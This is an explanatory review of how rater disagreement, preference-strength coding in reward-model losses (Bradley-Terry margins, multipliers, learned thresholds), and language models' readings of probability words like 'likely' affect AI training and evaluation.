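A more serious problem is that the ratio compares scores for different prompts. Suppose two raters see a mild, a moderate and a severe prompt about self-harm, and three similar prompts about fraud. The first rater gives 20, 50 and 80 in both themes, following severity. The second gives every self-harm prompt 80 and every fraud prompt 20, ignoring severity. The first rater has a ratio above 1 and counts as inconsistent, while the second has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent.

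This could easily happen in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues built the prompts to cover the whole range from harmless to clearly harmful. Some of the raters Ghafouri and colleagues removed may have been those who paid the most attention to differences between prompts.

Different meanings of "harmful" could then explain the main result. Some raters may take the word to mean "about a dangerous subject" and give high scores to everything in a theme such as self-harm. Others may take it to mean "likely to help someone cause harm" and give lower scores to the milder prompts. The first reading produces a low ratio and a high average, and the second the reverse. Ghafouri and colleagues found this pattern, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's ratio and average score. They didn't ask the raters what "harmful" meant to them, so this explanation is a guess.

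Weak opinions would push the ratio toward 1, because scores that don't depend on the content look the same however the prompts are grouped. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, so their answers weren't purely random. Better evidence for weak opinions comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

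In the most dramatic example, one rater scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But the group's averages also differed (80 and 65), so many people may have seen a real difference between the requests. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is stronger evidence of inconsistent scoring. The averages were almost equal (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Many of these raters probably had no settled view of how harmful the request was.

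Carelessness could produce the same swings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently, but they don't give figures for this. Their third pair, which contained harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, offers some support because only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. If raters were clicking at random, the rate should have been similar for all three pairs. Carelessness probably isn't the main cause, although even a hurried rater can recognize an obviously harmless question.

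The rewording test therefore suggests that some raters have weak opinions about technical prompts, but the ratio can't show whether a rater has weak opinions, gives the words different meanings, or distinguishes carefully between cases. Removing raters with high ratios might raise the average harm score without making the labels more accurate.

### Disagreement about words or about values

Li and colleagues assume instead that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in values. They designed PluriHarms to capture this disagreement, which averaging would hide. Participants with more experience of online abuse and heavy users of social media gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Some effects also depended on the subject. For example, the weight people gave to harm to children varied with their political affiliation.

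These characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of them included. Li and colleagues point out that this figure had to be small because most of the variation comes from differences between the prompts. They also found that safety models predicted a person's ratings better when adapted to that person, and they see this as support for taking individual values into account.

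However, better predictions don't prove that raters differ in their values. Raj applied his method to the same harm ratings and reduced the prediction error by 9.7% using only a baseline and a slope for each rater. A model adapted to one person may partly be learning that this person rarely gives a rating above 70.

Several kinds of evidence together could distinguish the explanations:

| Cause of disagreement | If the rater sees the same item again | What else a developer should find |
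|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | similar answer | raters rank the items in the same order and differ only in the words or numbers they attach |
| Different meanings of the question | similar answer | rankings differ, but move closer once the developer defines the quality more clearly |
| Different values | similar answer | rankings still differ after a clear definition, and fit the raters' other views and choices |
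| Weak opinions | answer often changes on difficult items | small changes in wording matter, while easy items get stable answers |
| Carelessness | answer often changes | even easy items get wrong or erratic answers |

The hardest case is a rater who ranks prompts in the same order as other people but gives every prompt a higher harm score. The matching order suggests different thresholds, but this rater may really believe that all the prompts are more dangerous. Asking for a concrete decision would help tell these apart. If one person scores a prompt 40 and another scores it 70, but both think an assistant should refuse it, they probably differ mainly in how they use the scale. If only the second thinks it should refuse, they more likely disagree about the harm itself or how much risk is acceptable, and changing the numbers to match would erase that disagreement.

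## What does a reward model learn from "slightly better" and "much better"?

Even if every rater meant the same thing by "much better", a developer would still have to decide what the phrase should do in training. Write g for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) for the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. The plain Bradley-Terry penalty, or loss, ignores the strength of the preference:

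loss = −log σ(g)

### Where the number can go

Regression avoids comparisons altogether. The model learns to predict the grade that a rater gave a single response, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted grade − rater's grade)²

A reward model trained to predict ratings uses the numbers assigned to the labels as its targets. If "mostly helpful" is coded as 3 and "perfectly helpful" as 4, the model learns to score such responses 1 point apart, however far apart the raters considered them.

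For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues kept the comparisons and subtracted a number m, the margin, from the gap:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 between two responses gets the same loss as a gap of 0 would without a margin, so the model has to score a strongly preferred response further above the rejected one. The margin usually comes from the phrase the rater chose, but Lambert also gives an example where grades of 5 and 2 produce a margin of 3.

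Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the release before HelpSteer3, multiplied the loss instead:

loss = −m × log σ(g)

Multiplying by 3 has much the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

The two formulas depend on different properties of the codes. If a developer doubles every code, the pairs keep the same relative weight in the multiplied loss, but the model needs a larger gap between the two responses' scores to reach the same margin loss. If the developer instead adds 1 to every code, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 3 and 4, "much better" counts twice as much as "slightly better" in the multiplied loss instead of three times as much. Codes used as multipliers therefore need a meaningful zero as well as equal steps. Llama 2's code for "negligibly better/unsure" was 0, which gives the plain loss when used as a margin but would remove the pair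 from training if used as a multiplier.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe another method, which they trace to Apple's 2024 language models. It treats the phrase as a probability p:

loss = −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g)

This loss treats each intensity phrase as a probability p. The example values for four phrases, from strongest to weakest, are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The loss is lowest when σ(g), the logistic function of the gap g between the two scores, equals p. That gap is 2.9 for the strongest phrase and 0.6 for the weakest. If the gap grows beyond the value for its phrase, training pushes the two scores back together, which none of the other comparison losses do.

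### One pair under three losses

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and the rater said "much better", which is coded as 3. The plain loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13. The multiplied loss is three times the plain loss, or 0.94.

These figures make the margin look far more forceful than it is. What matters in training is how quickly the loss falls as the gap widens, because that slope sets the size of the update. The slope is 1 − σ(g) for the plain loss, 1 − σ(g − m) for the margin loss, and m × (1 − σ(g)) for the multiplied loss. At a gap of 1 they come to 0.27, 0.88 and 0.81, so the margin and the multiplier push the scores apart about equally hard. At other gaps they differ a lot:

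| Current gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong response far ahead) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 (right response far ahead) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The multiplied loss produces its largest updates when the model reverses a strong preference, and the updates nearly stop once the order is right. The margin loss never produces an update above 1, but it keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores long after the order is right.

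When the margin loss is high on a correctly ranked pair, the update always widens the gap between the two scores in the right direction. Wang and colleagues worry that the loss could push the model away from its correct answer, but that pair alone can't cause this. A large update for one pair can disturb the model's rankings of other pairs, though, because the same model scores every response.

### What a margin of 3 claims

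In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of g between two responses' scores means the odds are e^g to 1 that a rater would pick the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, a gap of 2 means 7.4 to 1, and a gap of 3 means 20 to 1. Using 1, 2 and 3 as margins for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" therefore treats each step between phrases as multiplying the odds by about 2.7.

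A rater who chooses "much better" is describing how large a difference in quality is, not how many raters would agree, which is what the odds describe. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only slightly. With a risky joke, half the raters may find it much better than a safe one and the other half much worse.

The choice of margin can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose a reward model is trained on many similar pairs in which 73% of raters prefer the first response, and every rater calls their preferred response "much better". With the plain loss, the gap between the two scores ends up at 1, which the formula correctly converts to 73%. With a margin of 3 on every pair, the gap is about 3.5, which converts to 97%. With a margin of 1, it is about 1.6, or 84%. Multiplying every loss by 3 instead leaves the gap at 1, because all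 the pairs still have equal weight.

Some evidence supports using the codes 1, 2 and 3 as a measure of quality. The HelpSteer2 raters also graded each response for helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in grades. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one grade, and strong ones usually with a difference of three or four. But the grades are also words with equally spaced codes, so the correlation only shows that the two scales agree. It doesn't show that a difference of three grades corresponds to odds of 20 to 1.

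### How many mild preferences outweigh a strong one?

The multiplied loss counts a stronger preference as if it were several comparisons. Suppose a reward model sees 100 comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one that are otherwise equally good. The rater finds the short answer slightly better in 70 of them and the detailed answer much better in 30. With the plain loss, the model learns to score short answers 0.85 higher. With multipliers of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the short answers have a total weight of 70 and the detailed ones 90, so the model learns to score detailed answers 0.25 higher. If the multiplier for "much better" were 2, the weights would be 70 and 60, and short answers would score 0.15 higher.

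Steeper codes would favor detailed answers more. With a multiplier of 10 for "much better", the weights would be 70 and 300, and detailed answers would lead by 1.46.

The table gives the share of raters who would have to find the short answer slightly better before it scored higher, if everyone else found the detailed one much better:

| Loss | Codes for "slightly better" and "much better" | Share needed |
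|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | more than 50% |
| Margin | 1 and 3 | more than 57% |
| Multiplied | 1 and 2 | more than 67% |
| Multiplied | 1 and 3 | more than 75% |
| Multiplied | 1 and 10 | more than 91% |

The margin loss stays close to a simple count because its updates can't exceed 1, however strong the preference.

As in the earlier example where recoding reversed a ranking, the winner changes although no rater has changed an answer. A developer might well want detailed answers to win if they help a minority a great deal and bother the majority only a little. But the codes determine how many mild preferences equal one strong preference, a value judgment that raters never made. The multiplied loss also gives more influence to raters who use strong words freely, and to contractors who train their raters to do so.

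### What the Llama 2 tests found

Touvron and colleagues broke down the accuracy of their 2023 reward models by the phrase raters chose. On new comparisons about helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%, the final helpfulness model picked the same response as the rater in 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better/unsure". The phrases clearly carry information, at least about how predictable a choice is.

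The margin did not create this pattern, because a model without one showed almost the same decline. Touvron and colleagues compared it with two sets of margins:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
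| Accuracy with small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Either set of margins raised overall accuracy by about half a point. Most of the benefit was on the clearest pairs, and the larger margins did slightly worse on the closest ones. Tripling the margins changed overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, too little to be meaningful.

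This is one of the few tests in which only the numbers assigned to the phrases changed. However, Touvron and colleagues scaled all the margins by the same factor, so "significantly better" was worth three times "slightly better" in both sets. The test therefore can't show what would happen with different proportions, such as margins of 3, 1 and 0.5.

A reward model's scores can also become far more extreme without changing its accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin pushed scores toward two separate clusters, one high and one low, and that larger margins did so more strongly. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

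*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports a gain of similar size when GPT-4 rated the strength of each preference, using four phrases from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure". Adding the margin raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had labeled and from 60.8% to 61.7% on a wider test set. The authors call this gain substantial, though it is about one percentage point.

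Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements from it diminished after scaling. The Llama 2 data may help explain why. As the language models improved, raters chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better/unsure" more often, so fewer pairs had a large margin.

### Does multiplying work better?

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, using a language model with 70 billion parameters as the base. They trained each reward model twice, once directly from the language model and once from a regression model that had already learned to predict helpfulness grades. The scores are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response:

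| Loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplied | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 by itself. Further training with the multiplied loss raised that score, training with the margin left it unchanged, and training with the plain loss lowered it slightly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that multiplying the loss by preference strength makes the best use of that information. They also suggest that it may protect against errors, since raters make more mistakes when two responses are close and the multiplied loss gives those pairs less weight. If the benefit comes from giving unreliable labels less weight, the codes 1, 2 and 3 could work well even if they measure differences in quality badly.

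The lead is also small and uneven. Multiplying raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3% with the plain loss to 83.5%, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, saved several versions of the model during training, and reported the version with the best RewardBench score. They did this for every loss, but choosing versions by their RewardBench scores inflates the reported results and makes a one-point lead less convincing.

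The HelpSteer3 paper, by several of the same researchers, calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, which already score above 95%. The correct and incorrect answers to its math questions also use different formats, so a model can tell them apart without checking the math. Wang and colleagues instead used RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the worse response is longer or better formatted, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognize correct answers. They kept the multiplied loss because of the 2024 results. Their main comparisons vary the training data but not the loss, so they don't show whether multiplying helps on the newer tests.

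Afsharrad and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They trained three smaller language models on both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with several losses, then tested each one on RM-Bench and RewardBench. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Multiplied | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Phrase as a probability | 59.9% | 73.8% |
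| Learned thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% |

The multiplied loss beat the margin loss in seven of the 12 comparisons and lost in five, so the advantage it had in 2024 doesn't seem to be general. These comparisons don't include the plain loss, so they can't show whether using preference strength helped.

### Keeping the order without the spacing

The last row of the table is a method that doesn't need codes. Afsharrad and colleagues treat each phrase as a range of score gaps and let the training algorithm find the thresholds between the ranges. If g is now the first response's score minus the second's, and ζ is the upper threshold of a phrase, then

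P(this phrase or one less favorable to the first response) = σ(ζ − g)

Suppose the algorithm has set the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for the second response. For a pair with a gap of 1, the model predicts that raters will call the first response "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26% and "slightly better" 24%. It predicts a tie 20% of the time and a preference for the second response 18%. If the rater's answer had a low probability, training adjusts both the scores and the thresholds. Coding the three phrases as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 3 and 10 makes no difference, because the formula uses only their order. But the method uses one set of thresholds for all raters, so it doesn't correct for differences in how they use the phrases.

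On HelpSteer2 test pairs, this model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. These results are less impressive when compared with always answering "tie", which would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time, because about 22% of all HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses. The best of these results were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one step, worse than always answering "tie". These thresholds probably fitted badly, which would exaggerate the advantage of learning thresholds during training.

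When the learned-threshold model ranked a pair wrongly, its two scores differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a model trained with the plain loss. Afsharrad and colleagues see this as a sign of less severe errors, but it could also come from the scale of the scores. Their method penalizes large thresholds, which keeps all the scores in a narrow range. Dividing every score from the plain model by 7.6 would reduce its average gap on wrongly ranked pairs to 0.5 without changing any rankings.

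They also tested the effect of wrong strength labels by moving between a quarter and all of the training labels one step up or down at random, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels and between 80.8% and 84.6% with the altered ones. Oddly, it was highest when they had moved every label. This suggests that chance differences between training runs can change accuracy by several points, which is more than most of the differences between losses.

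Afsharrad and colleagues describe these changes as a model of raters with the wrong thresholds. But a rater who exaggerates would move every label in the same direction, whereas these changes largely cancel out. They also never reversed which response was preferred. The test shows that a reward model can rank responses well without precise strengths, but not that a consistent error in spacing is harmless, especially for the margin and multiplied losses, which it didn't include.

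*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces fixed margins with judgments of whether one preference is stronger than another, even when the two concern different prompts. If the reward model currently scores the two responses in the weaker preference 0.8 apart, the margin for the stronger preference is 0.8. This margin changes as the model learns. The method also uses only the order of preference strengths, but someone still has to decide whether a preference between two poems is stronger than a preference between two recipes.

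A reward model can also assign each response a probability for every rating on a scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the probability that A's rating is higher, so the distance between ratings doesn't matter. It would matter if a developer averaged the ratings to get a single score for reinforcement learning.

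### From the scores to the trained model

The effect of wrongly spaced scores depends on how the developer uses them. For most of the Llama 2 work, Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the language model on it. This method uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the gaps between them changes nothing. The spacing matters only if it changes which answer scores highest, as it did for the short and detailed answers.

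Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalize it for drifting too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap / β)

With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the model's odds of favoring A over B by 2.7, and a gap of 3.5 multiplies them by 33. The plain loss produced the gap of 1 and a margin of 3 produced the gap of 3.5, both from the same raters, 73% of whom preferred the first response. Too large a margin could therefore turn a moderate majority preference into something the model does almost every time.

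Real training stops before it reaches this ideal. Developers can also rescale the scores or choose a different β, and either would correct gaps that were all too large or too small by the same factor. But these adjustments wouldn't help if "much better" were too far from "better" while "better" and "slightly better" were correctly spaced, because shrinking the first gap would also shrink the second.

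The Llama 2 margins did make the scores more extreme, which directly supports the first part of this chain. The effect on a finished language model is inferred from the formulas, and the closest available test found little sign of it. Wang and colleagues used the plain, margin and multiplied losses to train language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the three models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of almost 3 points. The same team also tried reinforcement learning with a reward model built on HelpSteer2-Preference, but they used only their best one, which had the multiplied loss, so those results don't allow a comparison of the losses.

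A direct test would be to train two reward models on identical answers, one with codes of 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 1, 3 and 10, and then use each to train a language model. Each would need several runs because accuracy varied so much in the label-shifting test. The comparison should also include prompts on which many raters mildly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer the other. The codes are most likely to change the language model's behavior on these prompts, and an average score could easily hide the change.

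## Do language models read probability words as people do?

In the training methods above, a developer sets the number for each phrase. When a language model turns a rater's written comment into a score, the score depends on how the model reads the phrases in it. Models also use words such as "likely" to describe their own answers, and people have to interpret those words.

A model could interpret "likely" as 70%, as people do, and still be right only half the time when it calls its own answers likely. How it interprets the word and how often its "likely" answers are correct therefore need separate tests.

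### The number a model gives a word

Early language models barely responded to probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 on pairs of sentences, one with a probability word that fitted the facts and one with a word that was at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 favored the fitting word 45.6% of the time, no better than guessing, while two researchers doing the same task chose it 89.5% of the time.

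In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared GPT-4's numbers with those of the 123 people in the Illinois survey. The two matched for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even" but differed for 12 of the 17 expressions. For "likely", the medians were 15 points apart. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for "we doubt" by 40 points. This may be due more to translation than to the model, because a common Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

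In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They explained in the prompt that 0 means an event will not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it will happen, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave close to the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 in Mosteller and Youtz's human data. The models' average is close to the higher of the two common human readings of the word. The prompt also mentioned 50, which may have made the models more likely to give that number for a vague word.

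Most other words moved upward too. The published totals for pairs of opposites show roughly how far:

| Pair | Total for people | Total for models | Average upward shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely / unlikely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |
| probable / improbable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| very likely / very unlikely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| certain / impossible | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

The models' numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" add up to nearly 100, while people's add up to less. Giving both words in a pair higher numbers than people do brings the total closer to 100, so the models' totals aren't separate evidence that they are more logical than people. The size of this upward shift depends on which human data is used. In the Illinois survey, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 90, which would cut the shift for that pair to about 3 points.

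The evidence that negative words such as "unlikely" shift more than positive words is weak. The difference averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was only borderline significant. It was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues single out the upward bias of negative words in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call the difference between negative and positive words suggestive.

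Asking for explanations usually made a model's repeated answers more alike, but it made answers from different models differ more. It also introduced some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a 50 because it had no further context. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a 1, after reasoning about how rarely anyone would type the prompt's text.

### From number to word and back

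A model might give sensible numbers for probability words but describe a number with a word that it reads as a different number. To check this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number its phrase represents. If a model describes 72 as "likely" and then reads "likely" as 75, the error is 3 points. Each model did this 150 times.

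Some error is unavoidable because a model with few phrases has to round. If ten phrases divided the scale evenly, each would cover 10 points, and the starting number would be an average of 2.5 points from the middle of its range. With k evenly spaced values, the lowest possible average error is 25/k. A model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25.

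| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Twelve of the 19 models had errors below 10 points. Four small models did worse than always answering 50. For one of them, Mistral 7B, the final numbers had no detectable connection to the starting numbers.

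The lowest possible error is approximate. A model that reads "likely" as 70 one time and 80 the next returns more distinct numbers, which reduces the lowest possible error calculated for it. This overstates how far inconsistent models fall short, but only by a point or two, which is small compared with an error of 20.

Models can fail at turning numbers into phrases or at turning phrases back into numbers. Gemma 4 8B often chose about three different phrases when it was given the same number five times. GPT-5.4 nano chose phrases more consistently but was erratic when turning them back into numbers. A judge that reads comments only needs to turn phrases into numbers.

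The test takes only 300 short queries and can rule out a model that can't use these words consistently. But a low error doesn't prove that a model agrees with people, because a model that called an 80% chance "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 80% would also pass.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

These tests used words by themselves, but a rater's comment applies the word to a claim, and the model may already rate that claim as likely or unlikely. For example, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism.

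Belem and colleagues first used statements that nobody could check. For example, they told 94 people and ten models that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable Maria thinks this is. Seven of the models matched people's most common answers better than the average person did. This comparison favors the models, because it rewards giving the most common answer and the models' answers vary less than people's.

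The researchers then switched to true and false statements about simple facts, such as the capital of Peru. Whether a statement is true shouldn't matter much, since the question is still what the speaker thinks. Yet the six best models gave numbers averaging 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, a much larger gap than people showed. With 400 other statements, nine of the ten models had gaps of 6 to 17 points.

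The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". If that figure is an average over the same six models, this word accounts for half of the overall gap, and the other 13 expressions average less than 4 points. A small gap can be reasonable, because a word covers a range of probabilities and speakers tend to be surer of things that are true, but that doesn't justify a gap of almost 50 points. The models may have used the higher of the two human readings of "possible" for claims they accepted and the lower one for claims they rejected.

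All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. Petridis and colleagues cite the finding but deliberately left speakers and statements out of their own test, so their results for newer models don't show whether it has. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found a related problem. When a user says "I believe that" before a false claim, models often correct the claim instead of accepting that the user believes it.

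### How often is a model right when it writes "likely"?

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a table of how people read probability words can predict which of a model's answers are correct. The table gives values for 115 expressions, including 0.853 for "very likely", 0.655 for "likely" and 0.198 for "unlikely". It combines data from three psychology experiments and a 2022 review of earlier studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per value.

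The table's sources used different scales, and some of its values are odd. "Absolutely certain" is 0.92, lower than "certain" at 0.96 and "virtually certain" at 0.95. The 0.92 comes from people who rated phrases from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues converted those ratings linearly to a scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that the seven steps were equal and that the ratings measured probability.

The researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions using expressions from the table, then averaged the values of the expressions in each answer. They measured success by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher value than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. These averages scored above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on science exam questions, they also scored higher than two standard methods, one based on the probabilities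 the model assigns to its words and the other on whether repeated answers agree in meaning.

It failed for GPT-4o on school math problems, where the score was 0.41 and wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than correct ones. GPT-4o makes few mistakes on such problems, so this score probably depends on a small number of wrong answers. The prompt also told the models to include uncertainty expressions in their answers, so some hedges may reflect that instruction rather than low confidence.

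### Learning each word's value from the record

Duan and colleagues then developed VOCAL, a method that replaces the human values with ones learned from a model's past answers. Each expression has an adjustable value between 0 and 1. If c is the average value of the expressions in an answer, the loss for that answer is

−log c if the answer is correct

−log(1 − c) if the answer is wrong

Training adjusts the values to minimize the total loss. If an expression always appears alone, its best value is the share of answers containing it that were correct.

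Suppose a model wrote "very likely" in 100 answers and "I think" in 100 others:

| Expression | Correct answers | Human table | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 50 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| I think | 70 of 100 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The average loss for the "very likely" answers is 1.04 with the human value and 0.69 with the learned value, which is the lowest possible loss. A new answer containing both expressions would get the average of the learned values, 0.60.

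In this example, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one 40% of the time with the human table and 60% of the time with the learned values. The improvement comes entirely from reversing the order of the two expressions. Learned values of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same 60%, because the measure depends only on order. The real improvement for GPT-4o on school math was similar, from 0.41 to about 0.6. On science questions, VOCAL reached 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for a large Qwen model, so the words are a useful but imperfect sign of correctness.

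Many expressions are too rare for a reliable estimate, so VOCAL adds a penalty that pulls similar expressions toward each other:

penalty = γ × the sum over all pairs of (similarity × squared difference in value)

Here γ sets the strength of the pull. Similarity depends on how many three-part sequences two expressions share. If those parts are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, while "likely" and "very likely" share four of nine. The penalty would then pull "likely" toward its opposite more strongly than toward its near-synonym.

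Some of the learned values are hard to believe. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" gets 0.355 and "likely" gets 0.000. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" gets 0.997 and "highly likely" gets 0.008. With only 300 training questions from each set, a few wrong answers could push a rare expression to 0. The GPT-4o values are all multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places, and eight expressions, including "because" and "very likely", have exactly the same value. This pattern suggests very sparse data or an extra rescaling step, so reading 0.355 as a 35.5% chance of being correct would be risky.

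How often a model is right when it uses a given word also depends on the questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, calculated this rate for each expression used by seven models. The rates were off by about 8 percentage points on average for new questions from the same set, and by about 18 for questions from a different set. A word's rate tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy, so "likely" partly reflects how hard the questions are. A table based on easy science questions could therefore overstate how often a model is right when it says "likely" about harder legal questions.

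Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a similar problem in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each question repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original, rather than checking whether answers were correct. They treated few contradictions as a sign of confidence.

By this measure too, the words' values changed between question sets. GPT-5's typical error was 0.11 within a set and 0.26 across sets. The order of the expressions looked more stable only because Liu and Cohan counted unhedged answers as a category. Without that category, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The absence of a hedge is therefore a more dependable signal from these models than the choice between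 "likely" and "probably".

### Can one table serve both people and models?

VOCAL's values reflect how often a model is right when it uses a word, which can differ from the meaning the model gives the word. Duan and colleagues, however, attribute the human table's failures largely to models interpreting the words differently. Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, as one of 19 models. It ranked the expressions in the human order, and when it converted numbers to words and back, its error was only 7 points. Wrong answers or sparse data therefore explain a learned value of 0.355 for "very likely" better than a different understanding of the phrase does.

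One table of what probability words mean can work reasonably well for both people and the more capable models. The models' readings of "likely" and "unlikely" differ from people's by about 5 points on average, which is less than the 12 points by which two people typically differ over "likely". "Possible" needs separate treatment for both people and models.

Deciding how far to trust a model's answer requires a different table, based on that model's record with similar questions. A developer could use both tables in turn. If a model is right only half the time when it writes "very likely", the developer could replace the phrase with "about even", which people read as 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* automates the second step, choosing the replacement phrase, with human values from the same 2022 review that Duan and colleagues used. The result will be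 only as good as the estimate of the model's record, and that record may not hold for a new kind of question.

### When a judge scores a rater's comment

If a rater writes "it's possible that this dose is unsafe", an LLM judge should estimate what the rater meant from the human table rather than from its own record with "possible", because a person chose the words.

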